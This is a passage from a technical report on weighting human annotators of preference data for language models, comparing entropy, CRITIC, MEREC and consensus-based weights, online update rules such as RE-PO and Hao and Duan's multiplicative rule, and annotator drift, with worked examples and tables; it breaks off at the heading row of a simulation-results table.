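For the first response scored by Gus, Hana and Ivo, the three logarithms are 0.34, 2.30 and 0. The overall value is ln(1 + 2.64/3) = 0.63, which falls to 0.11 without Hana and to 0.57 without Gus. The changes over all four responses add up to 0.52 for Hana, 0.18 for Gus and 0 for Ivo, so Hana gets 75% of the weight and Gus 25%.

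MEREC therefore also rewards contrast, though less strongly here than the entropy method. In the example, Leo, the dissenter, gets 37% of the weight, while Jo and Kim get 31% each. The logarithm in step 2 makes an annotator's contribution larger on responses that the others scored low, and Leo scored those responses high.

### Weighting people by closeness to the group

*Deriving decision makers' weights in group decision making* (Koksalmis and Kabak, 2019) reviewed 55 papers on objective methods for weighting decision-makers and sorted the methods into five categories. The largest share of the papers used similarity. *An Optimization Model of the Acceptable Consensus and Its Economic Significance* describes a common version, which chooses the weights that minimize the distance between individual opinions and the group's opinion.

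In a simple form of this idea, d_j is the squared distance between annotator j's scores and the group average. The developer chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the sum of w_j² × d_j as small as possible. The solution is

w_j = (1/d_j) / (sum over annotators k of 1/d_k).

Without the square on the weights, the minimum would give everything to the annotator closest to the average.

Averaging Jo, Kim and Leo's scores gives 2, 2.33, 2.67 and 3. Jo and Kim each have a squared distance of 2.22 from the average, and Leo has 8.89, four times as much. The weights are therefore 44%, 44% and 11%. If the developer recomputes the average with these weights and then recalculates the weights, Leo's weight falls to 0.8%.

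The table compares the methods on these three annotators. In the last row, each annotator's weight is proportional to their average agreement with the other two about which response in each pair is better.

| Method | Jo | Kim | Leo, who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weight method | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| CRITIC | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| MEREC | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| Closeness to the group | 44% | 44% | 11% |
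| Average agreement | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The entropy method gives all three annotators equal weights because it considers each annotator's scores separately, and all three used the same four scores. CRITIC and average agreement both use the agreement between annotators, but they weight the annotators in opposite ways.

### Why contrast suits criteria better than judges

Rewarding contrast is reasonable when the columns are criteria. If every supplier charges the same price, price can't help anyone choose between them. Rewarding low correlation is also reasonable, because a criterion unrelated to the rest adds a new consideration, while one that nearly duplicates another counts the same consideration twice. Two criteria can also rank the options differently without either being wrong. For example, solar power can be cheap to install but produce electricity for only a small part of the day.

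Annotators who answer the same question are in a different position. If each pair has one right answer and people err independently, agreement is evidence of accuracy, so a formula that rewards low correlation rewards error. In the section on agreement, the kappas were 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.12 for Ben and Cleo. When annotators choose each side half the time, kappa equals the correlation between their labels, and everyone's standard deviation is the same. CRITIC's weights then depend only on the missing correlation:

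| | Ana (accuracy 0.9) | Ben (0.8) | Cleo (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed lack of correlation | 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36 | 0.52 + 0.88 = 1.40 | 0.84 + 0.88 = 1.72 |
| CRITIC weight | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Log-odds weight, as a share | 55% | 35% | 10% |

CRITIC ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. This does limited damage here, because any two of them still outvote the third and the result is a majority vote. But the problem gets worse with someone who answers at random. If two annotators agree fully and a third guesses, their summed lack of correlation is 1, 1 and 2, so the guesser gets half the weight, as much as Leo did for being exactly opposed. Using absolute correlations wouldn't help, since the guesser's correlations are already zero.

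CRITIC helps most when annotators copy each other or share a bias. In the first section's example, where two annotators of accuracy 0.8 always gave the same answer and outvoted a colleague of accuracy 0.9, weighting by log-odds gave the right answer 80% of the time. CRITIC gives the independent annotator a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each, so the pair counts as one person. Disagreements then end in a tie, and breaking ties with a coin flip gives an accuracy of 85%, which is better than 80% but below the independent annotator's 90%.

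But the correlations alone don't show whether an annotator differs from the group because they are independent and careful or because they aren't reading the responses. A developer who wants to correct for duplicated judgments needs a separate measure of accuracy alongside CRITIC. Decision analysts combine objective weights with weights from other sources, often by multiplying the two. Multiplying the CRITIC weight by the log-odds weight would remove the guesser, whose log-odds weight is zero. But Mukhametzyanov warns that multiplication can amplify errors when both weights are wrong in the same direction.

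### Sensitivity to the scale

The weights from both the entropy method and CRITIC also depend heavily on how the analyst rescales the table (*Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design*, 2024).

The entropy method described above uses shares of each annotator's total, so it favours annotators who give low scores. Suppose one annotator scores four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 7, 8, 9 and 10. They agree on the order and on the size of every gap, but the first annotator gets 92% of the weight because a one-point gap is a larger share of a smaller total.

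Max-min normalization before step 1 would make their weights equal, but it would turn both 5, 5, 5, 6 and 1, 1, 1, 10 into 0, 0, 0, 1, so a slight preference would look as strong as an extreme one. It would also divide zero by zero for someone like Ivo, who gives every response the same score. If the developer leaves Ivo out, the entropy method after max-min normalization gives Hana 80% of the weight, down from 99%. CRITIC gives her 55%.

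Mukhametzyanov shows how large these effects can be in an example with eight options and five criteria. The entropy method gave one criterion 61% of the weight with the raw values, 22% after max-min normalization and 8% after another linear rescaling. Another criterion's weight rose from 3% to 15% to 27%. Mukhametzyanov concludes that an analyst could manipulate the weights by choosing the transformation.

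Small changes in the data can also shift the weights. Changing one option's value on a criterion from 85 to 72 raised that criterion's entropy weight from 15% to 23%, while its weight based on standard deviation stayed at 21%. Replacing all eight options with similar ones lowered another criterion's entropy weight from 22% to 13%. A project that computed annotator weights from a few responses at a time could expect similar swings between sets, even if the annotators hadn't changed.

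The weight also depends on whether the outlying score is high or low. Mukhametzyanov calls it very controversial to assume that a criterion deserves more weight when most of its values lie near the minimum. Among annotators, this assumption favours someone who singles out a good response over someone who singles out a bad one. Scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1 − e = 0.43, while scores of 1, 10, 10 and 10 give only 0.13. The first annotator would get more than three times the weight of the second, though both have separated one response from the other three.

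### What happens with choices between two responses

Most preference labels are choices rather than scores, so they give these formulas very little information. If five people each choose between responses A and B, the table has two rows, and every annotator's column contains a 1 and a 0. All five annotators have an entropy of zero, so the entropy method gives them equal weights. MEREC fails because it requires dividing by zero.

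CRITIC produces a tie whenever annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. Their labels all have the same standard deviation, and the correlation between any two annotators is either 1 or −1, so each annotator's weight is proportional to the number of people who chose the other response. In a 4-1 vote, the four in the majority count 1 each and the dissenter counts 4. More generally, if a people choose one response and b choose the other, both sides have a total weight proportional to a × b. In a unanimous vote, every weight is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

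A developer could instead use one row for each pair, with a 1 if the annotator chose the first response and a 0 otherwise. This gives plenty of data if everyone judges the same pairs, but it doesn't rescue the entropy method. An annotator who chose the first response k times out of N has k equal shares, so the entropy is ln k / ln N and the unscaled weight is 1 − ln k / ln N. Over 100 pairs:

| Times the annotator chose the first response | 1 − e |
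|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 90 | 0.02 |

The weight depends only on how often the annotator chose the first response. An annotator who nearly always chose the second response gets about 22 times the weight of one who nearly always chose the first. Coding the second response as 1 would reverse this. CRITIC doesn't have that problem, but with enough pairs it produces the ranking shown for Ana, Ben and Cleo, giving the least accurate annotator the most weight.

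Scores for individual responses would suit the formulas better if each annotator scored the same set. Even then, a few responses give only a rough estimate of spread and an even rougher estimate of correlation.

### How much researchers have used these methods

Little or no published work appears to use the entropy weight method, CRITIC or MEREC to weight the annotators who label preferences for language models. The nearest examples either weight annotators with a different formula or use these methods to weight something else.

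Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, comes closest to the first kind. Annotators used sliders to say how much they supported and opposed each response, and the remainder up to 100% counted as hesitation. Support of 30% and opposition of 20%, for example, leaves 50% hesitation. The annotator weight was

w = α × consistency + β × expertise + γ × agreement,

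where α, β and γ add up to 1. Consistency depends on how much the annotator's hesitation varies, and expertise on their background and their performance on gold items. The formula therefore uses outside information, and it rewards agreement where CRITIC would penalize it. Du reports an agreement score of 0.82 with these weights, compared with 0.74 for a simple average. Some of this gain is to be expected, since the weights favour annotators who agree, and only five people used the sliders.

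Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, used CRITIC and MEREC to weight test datasets. They ranked embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that search engines use to find related documents. They combined three sets of weights (equal, CRITIC and MEREC) with five ranking methods to get 15 rankings for each set of datasets. They then looked for models that ranked highly in all 15, rather than assuming that any one ranking was correct. Only a small group stayed near the top across tasks, ranking methods and selections of datasets. A developer could apply the same check to annotator weights by testing whether a consensus label stays the same when the weighting formula changes.

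Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, used CRITIC to rate 158 benchmarks for language models, based on published results for 117 models. They scored each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement and how widely it is used to report results for capable models. CRITIC gave these qualities nearly equal weights of 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%. The top benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, scored 0.685 with these weights and would have scored 0.687 with equal ones.

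Zhu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that CRITIC gives more stable rankings than equal weights. When they added the most noise to the scores, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.858 with the original under CRITIC and 0.843 under equal weights. When they removed 60% of the models at random, the correlation was 0.926 under CRITIC and 0.930 under equal weights, and equal weights did slightly better at every level of removal from 30% up. These tests measure whether a ranking stays the same when the data change, so they can't show which weights are right.

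## Updating weights as new labels arrive

Over a preference project that runs for months, annotators join late, get tired or improve, so weights computed only once soon go out of date. An update rule revises the weights after each item or batch by comparing the new labels with a standard for the right answer. This standard can be the annotators' consensus, users' later choices, or the judgments of the model being trained. These standards can disagree, so the same label can raise an annotator's weight under one rule and lower it under another.

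### Agreement with the consensus

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* describes the simplest rule. Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. After each item, the developer takes the weighted vote as the right answer and adjusts the weight r of everyone who voted:

- If the annotator agreed with the consensus, r becomes min(2, r + 0.1).
- If the annotator disagreed, r becomes max(0, r − 0.1).

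Abstentions and tied votes change nothing. The rule needs no outside information, though in the paper's simulation it barely improved on a majority vote.

### Predicting what users will prefer

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a standard from outside the group. In each round, which might last a week, all N annotators see the same pairs of responses. For each pair, an annotator reports a probability between 0 and 1 that the first response is better. The developer averages the reports in proportion to the weights, trains the model with DPO and releases it. The developer then observes which response users prefer, and records a 1 for the first response or a 0 for the second. Each annotator's weight shrinks according to how far the reports were from these outcomes:

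new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error)

The squared error on one pair is (report − outcome)². A report of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 if users prefer the first response and 0.81 if they prefer the second. An annotator who always reports 0.5 has an error of 0.25 on every pair. All the weights fall over time, but this does no harm because the average depends only on each annotator's share of the total weight.

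The step size α controls how fast the weights move apart. For a project of T rounds, Hao and Duan set it to

α = (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T),

which is 0.12 for 5 annotators and 100 rounds. Suppose one annotator has a mean error of 0.05 and another 0.30. Their weights shrink by factors of 0.994 and 0.964 in each round. The better annotator is only 3% ahead after one round but has about 21 times the other's weight after 100.

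### What the regret bound guarantees

The rule comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single annotator in hindsight. Hao and Duan prove that, if the annotators report honestly,

regret ≤ 3 × √(T ln N / 2).

The proof tracks the annotators' total weight. This total is always at least the best annotator's weight, which shrinks slowly, but it shrinks quickly whenever the annotators with most of the weight do badly. Together, these facts bound the regret by ln N/α + 9αT/8. The first term is large when α is small, because weight takes a long time to shift to the best annotator, and the second is large when α is large, because lucky or unlucky results change the weights too much. The chosen α minimizes the sum.

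Since the bound grows with the square root of T, the bound on regret per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With 5 annotators and 100 rounds, the bound is 27, or 0.27 per round. A developer who ignored the annotators and predicted 0.5 for every pair would have an error of only 0.25, so the bound guarantees nothing useful after 100 rounds. Lowering it to 0.05 per round would take about 2,900 rounds, which is more than 50 years of weekly rounds. The actual regret will usually be much lower than this worst case.

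Hao and Duan also prove that a plain average can have regret that grows in proportion to T, so it never improves. Their proof uses an extreme case in which one annotator is always right and the others are so wrong that the average has a squared error of at least one half in every round.

In more ordinary cases, a plain average can do better than the best annotator. The three annotators from the first section have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 and err independently. If they report only 0 or 1, the best of them has a mean squared error of 0.10, while the plain average has 0.073. The multiplicative rule would still keep moving weight to the best annotator. With the step size for 100 rounds, that person would outvote the other two together after about 70 rounds, and the accuracy of the combined vote would fall from 92.8% to 90%. Regret doesn't include this loss because it is measured only against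 the best annotator.

### Whether annotators would report honestly

An annotator who thinks the first response is probably better might report 1 instead of 0.7 to pull the average further. Hao and Duan prove that this lowers the annotator's expected weight. If b is the probability that the annotator believes, the expected squared error is

(report − b)² + b × (1 − b).

The second part does not depend on the annotator's report, and the first is zero only when that report is honest. An annotator whose belief is 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21 when reporting 0.7 and 0.30 when reporting 1.

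The proof assumes that annotators want the largest possible weight. But their influence depends on their share of the total weight, and the report that maximizes their expected share can be slightly dishonest. Suppose annotators A and B have equal weights and judge one pair with a step size of 0.12. A believes the first response will win with probability 0.7 and expects B to report 0.9. If the second response wins, B will lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight A keeps will give A a larger share. A's best report is therefore 0.69, which hedges slightly towards that outcome, but the gain over reporting 0.7 is far too small to notice.

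A more serious problem arises if annotators care about the result and not just their weight, which is the motive Hao and Duan start from. With five equal weights, reporting 1 instead of 0.7 raises the combined probability on that pair by 6 percentage points. In a round of 50 pairs, this lowers the annotator's expected weight by only about 0.02%. Someone who cares about one topic could therefore exaggerate on it with little loss of weight, and in the final round there is no penalty for exaggerating.

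Hao and Duan's assumption that annotators want their own report to be the one selected also affects the comparison with the median. Under this assumption, everyone does best by reporting whatever the others report, even if nobody believes it, and the median's regret grows in proportion to T. When people instead want the outcome to be close to their own view, taking the median is a standard way to keep them honest, because exaggerating doesn't move it in their favour.

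The model's definition of honesty assumes that each annotator's own preference is also their forecast of what users will choose. An annotator who likes short answers but knows that users like long ones would earn more weight by reporting the users' taste. The rule therefore rewards annotators for predicting user behaviour, which may be what a company wants, rather than for reporting their own preferences.

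In their experiments, Hao and Duan used Reddit posts and summaries written by a language model, but generated the annotators' preferences and the users' choices at random instead of collecting them from people. With 5 simulated annotators, the weights ended up in the same order as the annotators' accuracy. With 100, the rule's regret per round fell towards zero, while the regret for the mean and the median stayed well above zero. These results confirm that the arithmetic works, but they don't show whether the trained model wrote better summaries, or whether real users would supply a verdict on every pair, which the rule requires.

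### The judgment of the model in training

RE-PO, short for Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, needs neither user outcomes nor several labels per pair. It is a form of EM in which the language model in training takes the place of the other annotators. Let p be the model's current probability that the chosen response really is better, and let η be the annotator's estimated reliability, meaning the probability that one of their labels is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this label is correct is

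w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses a response to which the model gives a probability of 0.3. Then w = 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. In log-odds, the annotator's label contributes 2.20 and the model's prediction contributes −0.85. The sum is 1.35, which corresponds to the same probability of 0.79. The model's prediction therefore counts as a second vote, weighted by its own log-odds.

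Training then uses the label in both directions. The loss is w times the loss on the label as given, plus 1 − w times the loss on the reversed label. With DPO, the label pulls the score gap towards the annotator's choice with a force of w − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary training. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9:

| Model's probability for the chosen response | Probability that the label is correct | Force in ordinary training | Force with RE-PO |
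|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

RE-PO reduces the effect of the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which have the strongest effect in ordinary training. If the annotator's estimated reliability η is above 0.5, even a very doubtful label still moves the model weakly towards the annotator's choice, because the force w − p stays positive. *RE-PO* describes very doubtful labels as reversing the direction of training, but this happens only when η is below 0.5.

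The developer then updates the annotator's reliability with a moving average:

new η = 0.9 × old η + 0.1 × (average w of the annotator's labels in the batch).

If the label in the example is the annotator's only one in the batch, their reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.889.

The paper's examples of doubtful labels do seem doubtful. In one, the prompt called for a single category number and nothing else. The dataset's preferred response contained the right number followed by a long series of unrelated questions and answers, while the rejected one contained the number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

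### What RE-PO achieved

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO with and without RE-PO.

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| UltraFeedback, no annotator identities | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| UltraFeedback, no annotator identities | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |

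Raw win rates on MultiPref rose too, from 39.3% to 44.4% for Llama and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Mistral.

The paper's main experiments, on UltraFeedback, treat all the labels as if they came from one annotator. With a single η for the whole dataset, w can differ between labels only because of the model's own probabilities. The largest gain in the table, seven points, therefore does not come from distinguishing between annotators. Much of the gain on MultiPref could also come from the model's probabilities. A run on MultiPref with one shared reliability would show how much the annotators' identities add, but the paper compares RE-PO there only with ordinary DPO.

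On UltraFeedback, RE-PO also improved three other training methods (IPO, SimPO and CPO) with both models, with length-controlled gains of 1.3 to 4.7 points. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that assumes every label has the same small chance of being wrong, sometimes did better. For Llama with SimPO, it reached 48.1%, compared with 46.9% for RE-PO and 44.5% for SimPO alone.

### When the model is a poor judge

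*RE-PO* includes a theorem that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that each update uses all the data and that the model is perfectly calibrated, so that responses it gives a 70% chance of being better are better 70% of the time. The calibration assumption limits the theorem's practical use, because a developer who already had such a model would have little need for more labels.

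A biased model can rank annotators wrongly. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the regular annotators were all wrong on 30 specialist pairs and the specialist was right on every pair. Suppose the model has learned the regulars' mistakes and always gives 0.9 to the response they would choose. If the model stays fixed and the developer repeats the update, the estimated reliability of each regular annotator rises to 1 and the specialist's settles at 0.75.

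A badly misaligned model could give high confidence to incorrect labels, so the method starts from models that already follow instructions well. In a test on a small model, with noise added to copies of a dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely matched the true ones. But added noise is an easy case, because nothing would lead a model to share errors of that kind.

### Learning when to reverse an annotator

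*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, January 2026) applies a related idea to robots that learn from comparisons of recorded movements. Each annotator has a trust value c that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, as θ does in the section on reliability.

Training adjusts c together with the reward model. Suppose A's score is 2 points higher than B's and c is 0.5, so the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 73%. If the annotator picks A, c rises by 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 times the learning rate. If the annotator picks B, c falls by 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 times the learning rate. Over many labels, c rises for reliable annotators and stays near zero for those who answer at random. It becomes negative for annotators who are consistently wrong, which reverses their labels so the model can learn from them. The additive and multiplicative rules can't do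 this because their weights never fall below zero.

The researchers tested the method with four simulated annotators, three of them reliable. When the fourth always gave the wrong answer, a simulated robot arm learned to sweep an object into a target almost as well as if it had trained on the true reward. When all four annotators had equal weight, the arm failed to learn the task. On a simulated running task, the method beat the alternatives but did worse than training on the true reward. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, the method did about as well as the alternatives on the running task.

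The method has the same ambiguity as the Dawid-Skene model. Reversing every reward and trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method works only if most annotators are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that robot tasks usually have a standard goal, whereas users of language models can reasonably differ over whether an answer should be short or detailed. Giving someone with unusual tastes a negative trust value would train the model to do the opposite of what that person wants.

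### One label under three rules

Suppose Mia chooses response B and four colleagues choose A. All five start with a weight of 1 or, in RE-PO, a reliability of 0.9. The model being trained gives B a probability of 0.3, but users later prefer B. For the multiplicative rule, the annotators report 0 or 1, the step size is 0.12, and this is the only pair in the round.

| Rule | Right answer | Mia | Each colleague |
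|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The consensus, A | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 1.1 |
| Multiplicative | The users' choice, B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.88 |
| RE-PO | Uncertain, but the model favours A | 0.9 → 0.889 | 0.9 → 0.905 |

Mia's weight rises relative to her colleagues' only under the multiplicative rule, which is also the only rule that requires waiting for the users. RE-PO penalizes her less than the additive rule does because it allows for the chance that she is right and the model is wrong.

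### How quickly to forget

If an annotator's reliability changes, old evidence about it becomes misleading. A moving average gradually reduces the influence of that evidence. At a rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so old evidence loses half its influence in about 7 updates. A higher rate makes the estimate respond to changes sooner but also makes it noisier.

The table's third column gives the typical error in the estimate for an annotator with a steady accuracy of 0.8, when each update uses one gold item. The last two columns give AlpacaEval 2 results from *RE-PO* for Mistral on UltraFeedback, where ordinary DPO scored 28.5% with length control and 28.6% without.

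| Rate | Updates until old evidence halves | Typical error | RE-PO, length-controlled | RE-PO, raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.01 | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.03 | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.09 | 35.5% | 33.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 33.4% | 34.8% |
| 1 | at once | 0.40 | 31.1% | 28.9% |

An error of 0.09 in an annotator's estimated accuracy is enough to distort a vote. If the true accuracy is 0.8, the correct log-odds weight is 1.39, but an estimate of 0.71 gives 0.90 and an estimate of 0.89 gives 2.09. RE-PO's estimates are less noisy than this because each update can average several labels.

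RE-PO's results depended heavily, and about equally, on the update rate and the starting reliability. The seven-point gain over DPO appears only at a rate of 0.1, and at the two slowest rates the raw win rate was below DPO's. The length-controlled win rate was 35.5% when reliability started at 0.9, but between 30.9% and 31.4% when it started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. This is odd because, at a rate of 0.1, the starting value keeps less than 1% of its influence after 44 updates. Either the first few dozen batches strongly affect the result or the scores vary a lot from run to run. The main experiments used the best settings from this comparison, so the seven-point gain probably overstates what a developer should expect.

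With many annotators, the starting value affects estimates for longer. If an annotator has only ten labels, each in a different batch, the starting value still makes up 35% of their final estimate. On MultiPref, a higher starting value moved most of the estimates closer to 1.

The multiplicative rule counts old errors as much as recent ones. Suppose Mia has a mean error of 0.05 for 50 rounds and 0.30 for the next 50, while Nik does the reverse. With a step size of 0.12, Mia has 4.6 times Nik's weight at the halfway point. Nik is the better annotator from then on, but his weight doesn't catch up until round 100. A developer could correct for this by moving every weight a small part of the way towards the average after each round, so that nobody falls too far behind to recover.

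Because the additive rule limits the range of each weight, an annotator's older labels can stop affecting it. However long an annotator's good record, 20 disagreements in a row reduce the weight from 2 to 0.

A fixed rate also works poorly when annotators have different amounts of experience, because it moves the estimate for someone with 10 labels by the same fraction as for someone with 10,000. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter, which can avoid this problem by keeping many guesses about each annotator's current accuracy.

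Suppose there are three equally likely guesses for an annotator's accuracy, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the annotator gets a gold item wrong. The probability of this error is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 under the respective guesses, so their shares become 11%, 33% and 56%, and the average estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.61. The filter then shifts each guess slightly at random to allow for changes in accuracy. One label moves the average a lot when the guesses are far apart, as with a new annotator, and very little when they are close together.

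Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracked annotators' true accuracy well without gold items and predicted the right labels significantly better than a majority vote of all annotators. A developer still has to choose the size of the random shifts, which is much like choosing a rate.

### Whether annotators change

The best update rate depends on how much annotators' accuracy changes over time. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed online workers for up to nine months as they described images, wrote questions about them or checked other people's answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy changed by about one point between the start and the end, while the typical individual's accuracy rose or fell by about three points. For question writing, predicting a worker's final accuracy from their average on the first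 five tasks gave a mean error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when using the average across all workers.

The researchers mostly measured accuracy against a majority vote of three workers, though their own judgments matched that vote on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 people, they used gold items and required some workers to reach 96% accuracy and others only 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so the lower standard didn't make people less careful. But of 267 people who needed 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Accuracy in a long project may therefore stay stable partly because weaker workers leave.

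These tasks mostly had clear answers. Preference labels may be less stable, as the spread of cheating in Buchholz and Latorre's voice comparisons suggests. Even in the study by Hata and colleagues, about 7% of the people who described images drifted into accurate but not very useful phrases that would fit almost any picture.

Averages over months can also hide short lapses. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked at 2,571 people who each sorted 200 small images into ten categories in one session. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. If everyone were steadily 95% accurate, chance would produce only one or two such drops. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images weren't the cause. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

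In one lapse, a person who had been almost perfect for about 120 images got much worse. In another, a person's accuracy fell to about 15% for some 20 images and then recovered. If a developer could check every answer, a moving average of accuracy with a rate of 0.1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.25 during the second lapse, while one with a rate of 0.01 would fall only to 0.80. In practice, gold items are a small fraction of the work, so a lapse of 20 images might contain only one gold item.

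Some researchers specify in advance how a worker's reliability changes over time. In *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) assume that an ordinary worker's label quality rises, then falls as tasks accumulate. They estimate how many tasks each person can do before the decline, and report better combined labels than methods that treat quality as fixed. However, a model built with a peak will produce one for anybody, so the estimated peaks aren't evidence that people follow this pattern.

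Mou and colleagues instead trained a system on how a person's accuracy changed during a session, so that it could choose between its own answer and the person's. In simulations based on the accuracy curves of three of the people with lapses, the system scored 0.9 to 3.5 points higher than one that did not account for time. Most of the gain came from information about how far into the session the person was. Removing all information about whether recent answers were right reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. That information was more useful when the expert's accuracy departed from the curve used in training, which a developer should expect with new annotators.

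Most annotators seem to be stable but a few have sudden lapses, so no single update rate suits both. A developer could update the weights slowly and check recent gold items separately. An annotator with 95% accuracy gets fewer than 16 out of 20 gold items right only about 0.3% of the time, so a score that low is a good reason to look at the annotator's recent work.

### When the pairs get harder

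Agreement between annotators can fall even when they are as reliable as before. As Meta found with Llama 2, the two responses in a pair get closer in quality as the model improves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same two annotators agree on 91% of pairs when the responses' scores differ by 3, but on only 61% when they differ by 1.

Harder pairs slow the growth of everyone's weight under the additive rule, so annotators who join late take longer to reach the maximum. The multiplicative rule is safe as long as everyone judges the same pairs, as Hao and Duan assume, because harder pairs then add to everyone's error. If people judge different pairs, the weights can be heavily distorted. An annotator who correctly reports 0.95 on easy pairs has an expected squared error of 0.045, and one who correctly reports 0.73 on hard pairs has 0.197. After 100 rounds with a step size of 0.12, the first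 would have more than six times the weight of the second, although both gave the best possible reports.

RE-PO partly accounts for how hard a pair is to judge. When the model gives both responses a probability of 0.5, w equals η and the annotator's reliability doesn't change. But if the model is overconfident about a close pair, annotators who disagree with it will still have their reliability lowered.

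A developer can separate the two causes by comparing annotators on the same pairs, as Mou and colleagues did with images. If everyone's agreement falls together, the pairs have probably become harder, and if one person's falls while the others' stays the same, that person has probably changed. This requires annotators to label some of the same pairs in every batch, but many projects collect only one label per pair.

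## How weights feed back into the labels, and what outside checks can do

Many weighting rules score annotators by their agreement with a consensus that the same annotators produced. The scores become weights in the next consensus, which is then used to score the annotators again. Because of this feedback loop, an annotator may have a high weight only because they were in the majority at the start. The loop takes several forms, and a check that breaks one often doesn't affect the others.

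### An annotator's own vote

The simplest loop arises because each annotator's vote is part of the consensus that scores it. Suppose three annotators with equal weights judge each pair and err independently. Two have accuracy 0.8 and the newcomer has accuracy p. The newcomer disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues vote the other way. This happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time when the newcomer is right, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time when the newcomer is wrong. The newcomer therefore agrees with the consensus with probability

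0.96p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.6p.

Someone who flips a coin has p = 0.5 and agrees 66% of the time. Under the additive rule, which adds 0.1 for each agreement and subtracts 0.1 for each disagreement, the coin-flipper's weight rises by 0.032 per pair on average and climbs from 1 to the cap of 2 in about 30 pairs. The weight tends to fall only if agreement is below 50%, which requires an accuracy below about 0.23, so even an annotator who is wrong three times out of four would slowly gain weight.

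The excess comes entirely from pairs on which the colleagues split evenly, because the coin-flipper then casts the deciding vote and so always agrees with the result. Even splits are rarer when each pair gets more votes. The table assumes that every colleague has an accuracy of 0.8.

| Votes per pair | Colleagues split evenly | Coin-flipper agrees with consensus | Weight falls only if accuracy is below |
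|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 66% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 15% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 7 | 8% | 54% | 0.45 |

The remedy is to compare each annotator with the consensus of the others and skip pairs on which the others are evenly split. The coin-flipper then agrees with the consensus half the time, so the threshold moves to 0.5 regardless of how many people vote. But with three votes per pair, this excludes 32% of pairs from the newcomer's score.

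The Dawid-Skene model also counts an annotator's own vote, but EM corrects for it. A version with one accuracy per person, starting from the majority vote, first estimates the coin-flipper's accuracy at 0.66. The coin-flipper's vote counts for less in the next round, so the estimate falls to 0.57, then 0.53, and continues towards 0.5, where the vote has no influence.

### A simulation of the additive rule

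In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi tested the additive rule on 12 simulated annotators. Five experts had accuracies between 0.85 and 0.97, five mediocre annotators between 0.58 and 0.72, and two adversarial ones between 0.35 and 0.50. In each run, 3, 5 or 7 annotators voted on each of 1,500 yes-or-no items. The task was modelled on sorting product names into categories such as milk or beer, not on choosing between responses.

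Beskorovainyi also trained text classifiers on labels from the same mix of simulated annotators and tested them against correct labels. The table gives the share of labels that each method got right, averaged over 60 runs, and the F1 score of the most accurate classifier (1 is perfect). That classifier scored 0.997 when trained on correct labels.

| Votes per item | Labels: majority vote | Labels: additive weights | Labels: Dawid-Skene | Classifier: majority vote | Classifier: additive weights | Classifier: Dawid-Skene |
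|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
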